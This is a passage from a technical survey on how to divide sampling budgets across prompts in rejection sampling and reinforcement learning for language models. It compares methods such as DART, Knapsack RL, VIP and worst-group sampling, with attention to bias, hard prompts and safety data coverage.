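Wang and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, a rule that took eight pilot samples per prompt and then gave all the remaining samples to the prompts with no passes. The resulting model had lower single-attempt accuracy than one trained with HORA on all four mathematics benchmarks, with 56.1% compared to 59.1% on one of them. On AIME 2025, it solved 17 of 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 21 for HORA. Four problems is a small difference, but the results don't support putting the hardest prompts first.

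A prompt that fails eight times isn't necessarily hopeless. In one of HORA's training runs, 15% of prompts had no passes in the pilots, and they received 58% of the adaptive budget. On average, each of these prompts got 104 extra samples and ended up with 3.6 correct responses, a success rate of about 3.5%, although some may have had many successes and others none.

So the trade-off depends on why prompts fail. Stopping early is sensible in a mathematics dataset with many wrong answer keys. In a safety dataset, the prompts where the model complies with a harmful request in all eight pilots are the ones where the developer most needs a safe example. Pass counts alone can't distinguish these prompts from math problems with wrong answer keys.

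### Estimates that go out of date

Suppose that early in reinforcement learning, a model solves a problem 1% of the time and fails every pilot attempt, so the rule stops sampling that problem. Training on similar problems might later raise the success rate to 30%, but the recorded estimate would still be zero. A model might also handle a safety prompt well at first, then become less reliable after being trained to be more helpful. If the rule no longer samples that prompt, the developer won't learn of the decline from the training data.

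Adaptive sampling can distort estimates even when the model doesn't change. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example with two options. The learner tries each once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to the first option.

Suppose both options succeed half the time. There are three cases for the first option:

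1. It succeeds on its first trial, which happens half the time. It then gets the third trial, and its average is 0.75 in expectation.
2. Both options fail, which happens a quarter of the time. The first option gets the third trial because of the tie, and its expected average is 0.25.
3. It fails and the other option succeeds, which also happens a quarter of the time. It gets no second trial, so its average stays at 0.

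Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.4375, below the true rate of 0.5. The result is low because a lucky start leads to more trials, which bring the average back toward the true rate, while an unlucky start leads to fewer, so the low average tends to stay.

Nie and colleagues proved that an option's average is too low in expectation whenever its number of trials depends on its own results and the rule meets two conditions. A better average must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and the results of an option that isn't chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Several common bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

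Rules that stop after a success have the opposite bias. If a prompt has a success rate of 5% and the model samples it until the first success, the recorded success rate averages about 16%. A developer who reuses such records will think hard prompts are easier than they are. HORA avoids both kinds of bias in its starting estimates by drawing new pilots at every training step and keeping no record from earlier steps. Nie and colleagues also tested a separate set of data for estimation and a statistical correction.

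Standard bandit algorithms do keep returning to options that look poor, but less and less often. A well-known one, UCB1, scores each option by its average so far plus a bonus of

√(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of plays and n is the number of times that option has been played. The rule then chooses the option with the highest score. The bonus grows slowly while an option goes unplayed, so the rule eventually plays every option again.

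Suppose an option's true average is Δ below the best option's. Unless the estimates are unusually far off, UCB1 chooses this option only while twice its bonus is at least Δ. Solving for n shows that UCB1 stops choosing it after about 8 ln T / Δ² plays, where T is the total number of plays across all options. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) uses the same term, plus a small constant, in its bounds.

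If two slot machines pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, the algorithm plays the worse one at most about 1,840 times in the first 10,000 plays and 2,770 times in the first million. This is efficient if the payouts never change. But later the algorithm may try the worse machine only about once in a thousand plays, so it could take a long time to notice if that machine improved.

### Equal shares, priors and floors

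Equal shares are the simplest protection against all these problems, because results never change how many samples a prompt gets. They are also the best fixed split when nothing is known about the prompts. Suppose nine of ten prompts always succeed, the tenth has a success rate of 5%, and the developer doesn't know which is which. If 100 samples are split equally, the hard prompt gets ten and has a 40% chance of at least one success. Any other split gives some prompt nine samples or fewer, and if that is the hard prompt, its chance is at most 37%.

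Equal shares also do best on average here, if the hard prompt is equally likely to be any of the ten. An eleventh sample would raise the hard prompt's chance of a success by 3.0 percentage points, while losing the tenth would lower it by 3.2. Moving a sample from one prompt to another would therefore lower that chance on average.

A uniform prior is a weaker protection. It lets a prompt receive more samples after any number of failures, but doesn't guarantee it any. In the HORA example with three prompts, the hard prompt gets no more samples if only four are left after the pilots, because the other two prompts have larger gains. The prior also causes some samples to be wasted on impossible prompts.

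A floor guarantees every prompt a minimum number of samples, whatever its record. The floor is three in VIP and two in Knapsack RL. If a prompt's success rate is 5%, two samples have only a 10% chance of producing a success, so a floor this low does little in a single round of rejection sampling, but it is more useful in a long training run. After 20 passes through the data, the same prompt has had at least 40 samples and an 87% chance of at least one success, and the rule has had 20 chances to update its estimate.

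If the average is eight samples per prompt, a floor of two commits a quarter of the budget in advance, and a floor of four commits half. AdaBoN's pilot samples act as a floor that commits three quarters.

### Guaranteed shares

Patil and colleagues studied bandits in which each option is guaranteed a minimum share of the plays. In one of their examples, an advertising system learns that it can earn more by showing an ad to men, so it shows the ad to fewer women. A guaranteed share would ensure that women see the ad at least a certain fraction of the time.

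Their method works with any bandit algorithm. Before each play, it checks whether any option has fallen behind its guaranteed share by more than a set tolerance. If so, it plays the option furthest behind. Otherwise, the bandit algorithm chooses as usual. Patil and colleagues proved that every option stays within the tolerance after every play, not just at the end. Each guaranteed share must be below an equal split, which is 10% with ten options.

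The reward lost to a guaranteed share depends on how long the process runs. Suppose the worse of the two slot machines is guaranteed 10% of plays. Over 10,000 plays it gets 1,000, which UCB1 might well have given it anyway. Over a million plays it gets 100,000, far more than UCB1 would choose. Each of those plays loses 0.2 on average, for a total of 20,000, or about 3% of what the better machine would have paid over the full million. With a guaranteed share, ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of plays instead of logarithmically.

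For training data, it makes more sense to guarantee shares to categories than to individual prompts. For example, a developer could reserve 5% of the samples for requests about self-harm. An advantage over rules that go by difficulty is that the category would get those samples even if the model passed every pilot. But the share may still be too small. If there are 160,000 samples in total, 5% is 8,000. A prompt that the model handles safely 99.9% of the time needs about 2,300 samples for a good chance of a mixed group, so 8,000 would be enough for only three such prompts. A guaranteed share also doesn't control how the samples are divided within the category.

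### Sampling for the worst-off group

A developer can direct samples to whichever group the model currently performs worst on, instead of fixing shares in advance. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) studies this for classifiers, such as a model used to decide on loan applications from people of different races. The aim is to find the mix of training data that minimizes the highest error rate of any group.

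The algorithm draws two examples at a time from one group. It adds one to the training data and keeps the other to measure how well the model does on that group. It then calculates an upper estimate of each group's error, which is higher for groups with few examples, and draws next from the group with the highest estimate. It also enforces a minimum that grows over time. After t rounds, any group with fewer than t^ξ training examples takes priority, where ξ is a setting between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.5, the minimum after 10,000 rounds is 100 examples per group, and most groups will have far more.

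In an artificial test with two groups, one easier to classify than the other, the accuracy of the worse-off group was highest when the easier group made up only about 23% of the training data. An equal split would have given the harder group too little data.

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy et al., 2020) proposes an even simpler rule, which trains at each step on an example from the group that is worst off under the current model. The paper proves that this rule reaches the best possible result for the worst-off group when the learning problem is convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck in a false solution. Logistic regression is convex, but language model training is not, so the proof doesn't cover language models.

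Worst-group sampling may let the other groups do worse if that helps the worst-off one. Shekhar and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the best mix gives every group the same error rate. One condition is that more data from a group always improves the model's performance on it. Prompts with wrong reference answers break this condition. A group full of them would remain the worst off however many samples it got, and the rule would keep sending it more. Worst-group sampling therefore needs a safeguard such as a maximum share for each group, the opposite of what the other adaptive rules need.

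The rule also gives few samples to a safety category with rare failures. If a model responds safely 99.9% of the time in one category and solves 40% of the problems in another, the error rates are 0.1% and 60%. The rule would direct samples away from the safety category unless the developer counted an unsafe response as much worse than a wrong answer.

### Worst-group methods for language models

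Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, adapted worst-group training to GRPO, grouping prompts by difficulty rather than topic. They record how often a set of eight responses to a prompt includes at least one correct answer, and sort prompts into ten bins by this rate. Prompts move between bins as the model improves.

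Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps the number of samples per prompt the same and gives more weight in training to bins of prompts with a higher average loss. Rollout-GDRO varies the number of samples per prompt between bins while keeping the overall average at four. A bandit algorithm chooses the number for each bin, and a penalty on compute keeps the total within budget.

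Panaganti and colleagues found that Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO both improved average results on mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 62.0% with ordinary GRPO to 67.6% with Prompt-GDRO and 67.8% with Rollout-GDRO. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate all three. In a smaller test of Prompt-GDRO, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

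However, neither method guarantees more samples for the hardest prompts. Rollout-GDRO gave each prompt about 2 to 12 samples, with the most going to what Panaganti and colleagues call the "transition zone". Prompt-GDRO shifted the extra weight toward bins where 60% to 90% of the sets of eight responses contained a correct one. If the responses are independent, each has about an 11% to 25% chance of being correct. These prompts are moderately hard, similar to those to which Knapsack RL assigns the highest value. By the same calculation, prompts in the lowest bin have success rates below about 1.3%.

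The reason is probably how GRPO defines loss. When every response in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, so the group adds almost nothing to the loss and its bin doesn't appear to have a high loss. Extra weight wouldn't help such a group anyway, because Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages by the weight, and the result would still be zero. The group first needs a successful response, which only more samples can provide.

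Panaganti and colleagues also describe a floor that mixes in some equal weighting so that every bin keeps a minimum share. But the update they give uses the weights from before this mixing. In practice, a limit on how low a bin's score can go keeps its weight above zero.

### Categories that no guarantee covers

Any guarantee for groups requires someone to define the groups. In the set of 10,000 prompts with three in Welsh, a floor would protect the Welsh prompts even if nobody had identified their language. A guaranteed share would protect them only if the developer had made Welsh a category. If the category were "languages other than English", the whole share could go to French and Spanish prompts, and the category's average might still look acceptable.

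Grouping prompts by difficulty doesn't solve this. Panaganti and colleagues' method could put three Welsh prompts in three different bins, each with hundreds of English prompts of similar difficulty. It would treat each Welsh prompt like the rest of its bin, and no statistic would show how well the model was doing in Welsh. Panaganti and colleagues leave safety objectives and robustness to such hidden subgroups for future work.

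Worst-group sampling also relies on a supply of new examples, because the algorithm from Shekhar and colleagues can draw another example from any group. A developer with three Welsh prompts can generate thousands of responses, but those responses would still cover only three requests. If the set contains no Welsh prompts, changing how the samples are divided can't add any.

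## Experiments on datasets built by sampling and filtering

The effect of an allocation rule is easiest to see in rejection sampling, because researchers can count the examples for each prompt in the finished dataset. They have done this mostly for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### What equal sampling leaves out

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, audited the part of MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of model-written solutions, that was built from the training questions of MATH. MATH is a collection of competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems in MATH, but in MetaMathQA it supplied only 10.5% of the examples, and 51.1% of its questions had no new response. Tong and colleagues attribute this to making the same number of attempts at every question.

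Most of the missing questions were probably solvable. Tong and colleagues gave 500 MATH test questions to DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model trained for mathematics. It solved 90% at least once with a little over 100 attempts per question, and more than 99% with enough attempts. GPT-3.5 wrote the MetaMathQA responses, so the test doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 could have solved the missing questions, but a much cheaper model could produce correct answers.

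Those gaps have since closed. The 7-billion-parameter model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) solves about 95% of the same 500 questions on a single attempt. But the imbalance results from success rates, so it reappears on whatever problems the current model solves less often, as in Chaudhry's 2026 experiment with counting problems.

### DART's two remedies

Tong and colleagues' DART (Difficulty-Aware Rejection Tuning) sets a target number of correct responses per question, instead of a number of attempts. In the Uniform version, the model answers each question until it has 40 correct responses. In the Prop2Diff version, the target is proportional to the question's fail rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions.

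Both targets take more attempts to reach as success rates fall. Under Uniform, a question with a 50% success rate needs about 80 attempts, and one with a 1% success rate needs about 4,000. Under Prop2Diff, the first question needs 96 correct responses, or about 192 attempts, and the second needs 190 correct responses, or about 19,000 attempts. DART therefore caps the number of attempts per question and keeps the correct responses produced within that cap.

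The cap on attempts per question largely determines how much compute is needed. With a cap of 2,048, over 90% of questions reach the Uniform target, and the whole dataset takes about 5 million samples. Prop2Diff needs a cap of about 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to reach its target on as many questions. Tong and colleagues continued until over 95% of questions reached their targets, which took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 chip. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might work nearly as well with far less compute.

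Prop2Diff can also leave out easy questions. If the top target were 10 instead of 192, a question the model fails 2% of the time would have a target of 0.2 correct responses, which rounds to zero. DART prevents this by including at least one model-written response for every question, provided the model can produce one.

Tong and colleagues then trained four models on datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

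| Model | Ordinary rejection sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones gained about 1 point or less. Tong and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions, so new questions would help them more than new answers. Prop2Diff also lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

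The datasets are equal in size but took very different amounts of sampling to build. The comparison therefore shows that a dataset with more hard examples trains a better model than one of the same size with fewer. It doesn't show that DART is the best use of a fixed sampling budget, because a developer could have spent the same compute on a much larger ordinary dataset.

*FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with rejection sampling at about equal generation compute. The method starts new attempts partway through earlier ones, favoring steps that have led to correct answers. On hard English-language problems, it produced 5.9 correct solutions per problem, compared with 3.5 for rejection sampling, and used slightly fewer tokens. A model trained on up to 16 of its solutions per problem averaged 55.6% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for rejection sampling. However,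 the method found more solutions to problems that were already solvable and hardly increased the share of problems solved at least once, which was 61.7% against 61.3% for rejection sampling in a separate test on 300 competition problems with 25 attempts each.

### One example is enough for some prompts

Tong and colleagues also tested removing the guarantee for easy questions. On small datasets, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points. The difference shrank as the datasets grew, because larger targets gave most easy questions an example anyway.

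They also tried the reverse, adding one correct response for every hard question to an ordinary dataset. This barely helped on MATH. The model therefore learned a good deal from a single example of each easy problem but little from a single example of each hard one. This is a weakness of coverage as a measure, because a dataset can have an example for every prompt and still contain too few hard examples to learn from.

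The weakness matters for schemes that stop at the first success. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 2 attempts per problem, then 10 more for problems still unsolved, then 100 more for those that remain. Under this scheme, a problem with a 1% success rate has about a 68% chance of getting at least one correct solution, but it gets only about one on average.

Some recent recipes remove easy prompts on purpose. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) splits each source's problems into an easier and a harder cluster and discards the easier one. It then divides the examples among sources using a softmax, which makes each source's share proportional to e raised to its average difficulty. Two sources with average difficulties of 1 and 2 would get 27% and 73%. Given DART's GSM8K result, developers who use such a filter should check that the model can still do the easy tasks.

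It also matters which model the developer uses to measure difficulty. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) found that ordering data by an outside model's difficulty scores often lowered accuracy, while using difficulty measured on the model being trained improved it. DART used fail rates from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL for all four models, so its results might have been better with separate estimates for each model.

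### Repeated rounds of self-training

In the DART experiments, one model generated the data and others learned from it once. In self-training, a model learns from its own correct answers, generates a new dataset and repeats the process. If the first dataset has few answers to hard prompts, the model may improve mainly on easy prompts, and the next dataset may have an even smaller share of answers to hard ones.

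In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied tail narrowing in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tail narrowing is the gradual disappearance of unlikely outputs, including solutions to hard problems, from the data. Most of the improvement came in the first round of self-improvement, and accuracy stopped rising after the third. The models' own data covered fewer hard problems and had shorter answers than the original human-written solutions. Adding a reference solution for every problem without a correct response improved accuracy.

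Their remedy, Guided Self-Improvement, gives the model hints on problems it solves less than half the time. One version shows it the complete reference solution. Another, called state reset, shows it more steps of that solution after each failed attempt and lets it finish. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, with accuracy averaged over three benchmarks whose training problems were in the data.

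| Method | Total samples | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 more on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 more on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Hints from the full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| State reset | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Extra sampling without hints raised coverage by about 20 percentage points but accuracy by only about one point. State reset did much better with a quarter of the samples. It also beat full-solution hints despite covering fewer problems, and the same was true for the other three models. Ding and colleagues found that a model given the full solution tends to skip steps, so its answers are less useful as training examples.

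These hints require a worked solution to every problem. A developer with only final answers can have the model work backward from them, but this helped less, particularly with weaker models.

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to models that handle images as well as text. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on its own solutions for five rounds. The share of the data from problems that the model always solved grew, while the share from problems that it solved a quarter of the time shrank. Answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter. A model with 16 samples per problem scored 3.9 points higher than one with 4 after the first round, but 0.4 points lower after the fifth. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

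*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly self-training covers easy and hard questions, mainly using Llama 3.2 3B. In ten rounds of self-training on science questions, the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions that began in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. These figures show that the imbalance lasts, but not that it grows.

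Their own method prioritizes questions the model hasn't attempted recently, then those with the lowest success rates. It keeps more easy questions while the model is weak. It had the highest accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less training compute, on average, than the most accurate alternative. *HS-STaR* (2025) also avoids putting the hardest problems first, giving extra samples to problems at the edge of the model's ability. It beat a version that didn't reallocate samples.

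Fixing the imbalance may not require new samples. Guo and colleagues compared four remedies on Qwen2-VL-7B, starting from eight samples per problem. Ordinary self-training averaged 41.0% on three benchmarks after the final round. Limiting each problem to four correct answers gave 41.8%. Drawing extra samples in proportion to each problem's failures gave 42.5%, and hints gave 42.3%. Copying existing correct answers until every solved problem had eight examples gave 42.8%.

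Differences of half a point between remedies mean little, but copying uses no generation compute and did about as well as the methods that need it. Much of the benefit of adaptive sampling may therefore come from giving hard problems more weight in training, which a developer can do without generating more samples. Copying can't help when a problem has no correct answer to copy, so the case for extra samples is strongest for those problems.

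A developer also has to decide how large a budget to give each round. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that budgets that grow from round to round consistently beat constant ones in both image denoising and mathematical reasoning.

### Answers that pass the check

Sampling a hard problem many times gives the model more chances to reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the reasoning behind correct answers and found that favoring hard questions raised the rate of flawed reasoning by 9% on average, so their method keeps some easier questions. Ding and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their study.

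The effect would be larger with a less reliable check. Suppose a judge approves every good response and mistakenly approves 1% of bad ones. About 1% of the approved responses would be bad for a prompt with a 50% success rate, compared with about half for a prompt with a 1% success rate. A rule like DART's Uniform would keep sampling the harder prompt until it had 40 approved responses, about 20 of which would be bad.

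Removing wrong answers may not be necessary when a strong model writes long reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and trained a smaller model on different selections of them. Training on all the answers gave an average score of 41.9 on eight benchmarks, and training on a random half gave 41.6. A selection of the same size as the random half, made after another model checked the answers, gave 40.0. A 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes work in which model-written reasoning with errors was better training data than examples people had constructed.

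If wrong answers can stay in the data, equal sampling no longer removes hard prompts, and the imbalance that DART corrects largely disappears. Keeping wrong answers probably wouldn't work for safety, though. A wrong solution to a geometry problem can still contain many useful steps, but a harmful response to a dangerous request demonstrates the behavior that training should prevent.

The experiments on mathematics, science and code can show how the mix of examples affects benchmark scores, but not what happens when no answer key exists. For example, a question about how to talk to a friend about their drinking has no reference answer with which to calculate a fail rate, filter the responses or test the trained model. A developer could use a judge for all three, but then the judge's mistakes would affect both the allocation and the measurement of its success.

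### New prompts or more samples

All these methods divide samples among a fixed set of prompts. The developer could instead spend the budget on new prompts with fewer samples each. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived an upper bound on the gap between a model's measured performance on sampled prompts and its true performance. With n prompts and K samples for each, the part of the bound that comes from sampling is proportional to

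1/√n + 1/√(nK)

The first term comes from sampling only some of the possible prompts, and the second from sampling only some of the possible responses. If every sample takes the same compute, a fixed compute budget fixes nK, so the second term is constant. The first is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one sample per prompt. With 10,000 samples, using 10,000 prompts gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Using 1,250 prompts with eight samples each gives about 0.028 + 0.01 = 0.038, nearly twice as much.

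The answer changes if each new prompt has its own cost. A model has to process a prompt before it can respond, and it can reuse that work for further responses to the same prompt. If processing costs c₁ and generating a response costs c₂, the bound is lowest at

K = (c₁/c₂)^(2/3)

or at one sample per prompt if the formula gives less than one. If processing a long document costs eight times as much as writing a short summary, the best number is four. For a short mathematics question with a long solution, it is still one. The same algebra applies to any cost that a developer pays once per prompt. If an expert's fee for writing a prompt equals the cost of 1,000 samples, the best number is about 100.

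Tang and colleagues also give a version that favors more samples per prompt when rewards for responses to the same prompt vary a lot compared with how much the average reward varies between prompts.

The bound doesn't describe rejection sampling, because it doesn't account for discarding failed samples. With one sample per prompt, 95% of prompts with a 5% success rate would end up without an example. GRPO can't use single samples. The bound also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will face in use, so it doesn't apply to a thousand near-copies of existing prompts.

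Experimental results are mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares seven datasets of mathematics and code, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. In a regression on the logarithms of the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in prompts was associated with a gain of 4.8 points in accuracy, compared with 2.6 points for responses per prompt. This supports using compute for more prompts, but seven datasets are very few, and some of them increased both quantities at once.

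More responses per prompt still improved accuracy. The last dataset in the series had about the same prompts as the one before it but nearly twice as many responses for each, and accuracy on AIME25 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found a similar effect for questions with images, where going from one answer per question to eight raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2.

In both cases the dataset grew with the number of answers, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of training updates, several passes over a small dataset beat fewer passes over a large one. Longer training is less likely to explain the AceReason result, because its developers trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped improving.

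Guha and colleagues held the dataset at 31,600 examples, so more answers per question meant fewer questions. For science data without duplicate questions, the average score was 35.0 with one answer per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with 16, even though the dataset with 16 had only about 2,000 different questions. On mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. Using more sources of questions didn't help either. For code, questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, while questions from 16 sources gave 36.4.

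The benchmarks in these tests contain mathematics, code and science problems, so a narrow set of good questions can cover most of the skills they measure. Alignment data must cover many more kinds of requests. If a developer replaced the three Welsh prompts in the earlier example with more answers to English ones, none of these benchmarks would measure the loss.

A developer can also use a prompt with no successes as a model for new ones. In reinforcement learning, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts from the verified solution to a problem the model has not solved and identifies the reasoning steps it requires, in order to create different problems that need the same steps but that the model can sometimes solve. This could turn a prompt that yields no training signal into several that do, but only if a verified solution is available.

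## Experiments in reinforcement learning on mathematics

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new data after every update, so a prompt that provides no training signal in one batch may still provide some later. Most experiments on adaptive allocation in this setting also use mathematics problems. The models are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and researchers usually compare their own method with uniform GRPO.

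### How much of a uniform budget is useful

Li and colleagues, who developed Knapsack RL, first measured what share of samples contribute to the update in an ordinary GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of 17,917 problems, for 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and eight samples per problem. Only samples from mixed groups contribute, and their share stayed below 60% throughout training.

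The cause of the waste changed during the run. In the first 70 steps, roughly one pass through the data, up to 95% of groups contained only failures. Between steps 70 and 600, the share of useful samples could stay above 40%. After that, groups with only successes became common, while about 20% of groups still contained only failures. By the last step, about 20% of samples were useful.

Many of the problems the model still fails at this stage are solvable. In a parallel run with Knapsack RL, the model had no successes on 3,596 problems at the end, but it had solved 577 of them at least once earlier in training.

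*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing with larger groups. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems on a single try but 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. Groups with only correct answers can be just as misleading. For a partly trained version of the model, 35.3% of groups of four were entirely correct, compared with 10.2% of groups of 256.

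### Knapsack RL's results

Li and colleagues then trained four models with GRPO and with Knapsack RL, using 2,048 samples per step with both. Knapsack RL increased the share of useful samples by 20 to 40% and gave some problems as many as 93 samples. The table gives average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with 16 attempts per question.

| Model | GRPO | Knapsack RL |
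|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% | 47.5% |

The reported gains are about 2 to 4 points, but the gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is probably too high. The other averages match the individual benchmark scores if AIME, which combines two years of a competition, counts twice. Calculated the same way, the GRPO average for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is 61.3%, and the gain is only 0.6 points.

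Adaptive allocation helped more when samples were scarce. With an average of four samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.8% with GRPO and 45.5% with Knapsack RL. GRPO needed eight samples per problem to do about as well, so Li and colleagues say their method performs like GRPO with about twice the compute.

Knapsack RL's formula gives no value to a problem without a recorded success, so Li and colleagues added a fallback. It first estimates how many samples the other problems need for a good chance of a mixed group, then divides the rest among the unsolved ones. In their example, eight problems share 64 samples. The model always solves six of them, solves one 90% of the time, and has never solved the last. The fallback reduces the 90% problem's share from 50 samples to 23 and raises the unsolved problem's share from 2 to 29.

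Removing the fallback made training unstable and worsened the results. However, the unsolved problems get only leftover compute, so they benefit most late in training, when the model has mastered many of the others.

Li and colleagues also counted problems by difficulty at the end of training. The model had no successes on 3,793 problems with GRPO and 3,596 with Knapsack RL, a difference of about 1% of the dataset. It always solved 8,676 problems with GRPO and 9,274 with Knapsack RL. Knapsack RL therefore did more to make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve than to help it solve new ones. The difference in problems with no successes may also be partly an artifact, because drawing more samples for a problem makes at least one success more likely even if the model is no better at it.

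### Filtering out all-pass and all-fail groups

A common alternative to adaptive allocation is dynamic sampling, which comes from DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO. It generates the same number of samples for every problem, discards groups that contain only successes or only failures, and draws new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. If a quarter of groups are mixed, filling the batch takes about four times as many samples as it would without filtering.

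Xiong and colleagues object that filtering removes hard problems from training. The filter keeps almost every problem with a success rate near 50%, but few that the model nearly always fails. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the 20% of groups that still fail late in training. They argue that reinforcement learning often makes progress by turning failures into successes, so dropping these problems removes an important source of improvement.

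This objection is stronger against some kinds of filtering than others. A group with only failures adds nothing to a GRPO update, so discarding it loses no training signal from the hard problem. The replacement groups come mostly from problems of moderate difficulty, and the hard problem is no more likely to produce a group with both successes and failures. Permanently removing a problem does more harm, because the model may learn to solve it later.

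Before training, Xiong and colleagues also permanently removed every problem that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts or solved more than 37.5% of the time. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so their results provide little evidence about the hardest problems.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, with the same total number of samples, filtering raised GRPO's average from 45.2% to 46.2%, while Knapsack RL reached 47.5%. Combining the two gave 46.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer updates, since filtering uses several rounds of samples per update.

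*CuSearch* (2026) found the reverse order when it trained models to answer questions by searching for documents. With 192 samples per step, filtering improved average accuracy over GRPO by 5.9 points. AR3PO, an adaptive method that gives more samples to prompts with intermediate pass rates, improved it by 5.1 points. Adaptive allocation is therefore not clearly better than filtering when both get the same budget.

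### Methods that reduce gradient noise

GVM, the rule from Yao and colleagues that usually favors hard prompts, raised GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.1% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 49.1% to 49.9%, which they describe as comparable. Much of the larger model's gain comes from small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Its accuracy there rose from 20.8% to 22.9% with eight attempts per problem, or five more correct answers out of 240.

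The comparison may also favor GVM, because its pilot samples appear to come on top of the stated budget. With eight pilots and an average of eight further samples per problem, it would generate about twice as many samples as GRPO with eight. Yao and colleagues report that training needed about half as many updates at this setting when they applied the rule to a form of rejection sampling. If each update takes twice the samples, generation compute stays about the same. With 32 pilots and 32 further samples, training needed about a quarter of the updates, which would still cut generation compute by about half.

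Nguyen and colleagues tested VIP, which favors prompts with success rates near 50%, on three models. They combined it with either Dr. GRPO or RLOO and used an average of 8 or 16 samples per problem. Testing on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 gave 24 comparisons at equal budgets. VIP raised average accuracy in 19, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. Its extra calculations added only about 1% to training time.

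The largest gains came where the baseline was weak. With RLOO and eight samples per problem, VIP raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 3.4% to 9.7% on AIME 2024. But Dr. GRPO reached 7.9% without VIP, and RLOO with uniform allocation scored only 3.0% when its budget was doubled. A run that doesn't improve with twice the samples probably has some other problem, so better allocation may not account for the full 6-point gain.

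### Sampling until a group is informative

Xiong and colleagues' method, Reinforce-Ada, maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate itself. Raising one problem's success rate from 1% to 2% adds very little to the ordinary objective, but with the logarithm it counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Since the derivative of log p is 1/p, a problem with success rate p gets a weight in training proportional to 1/p.

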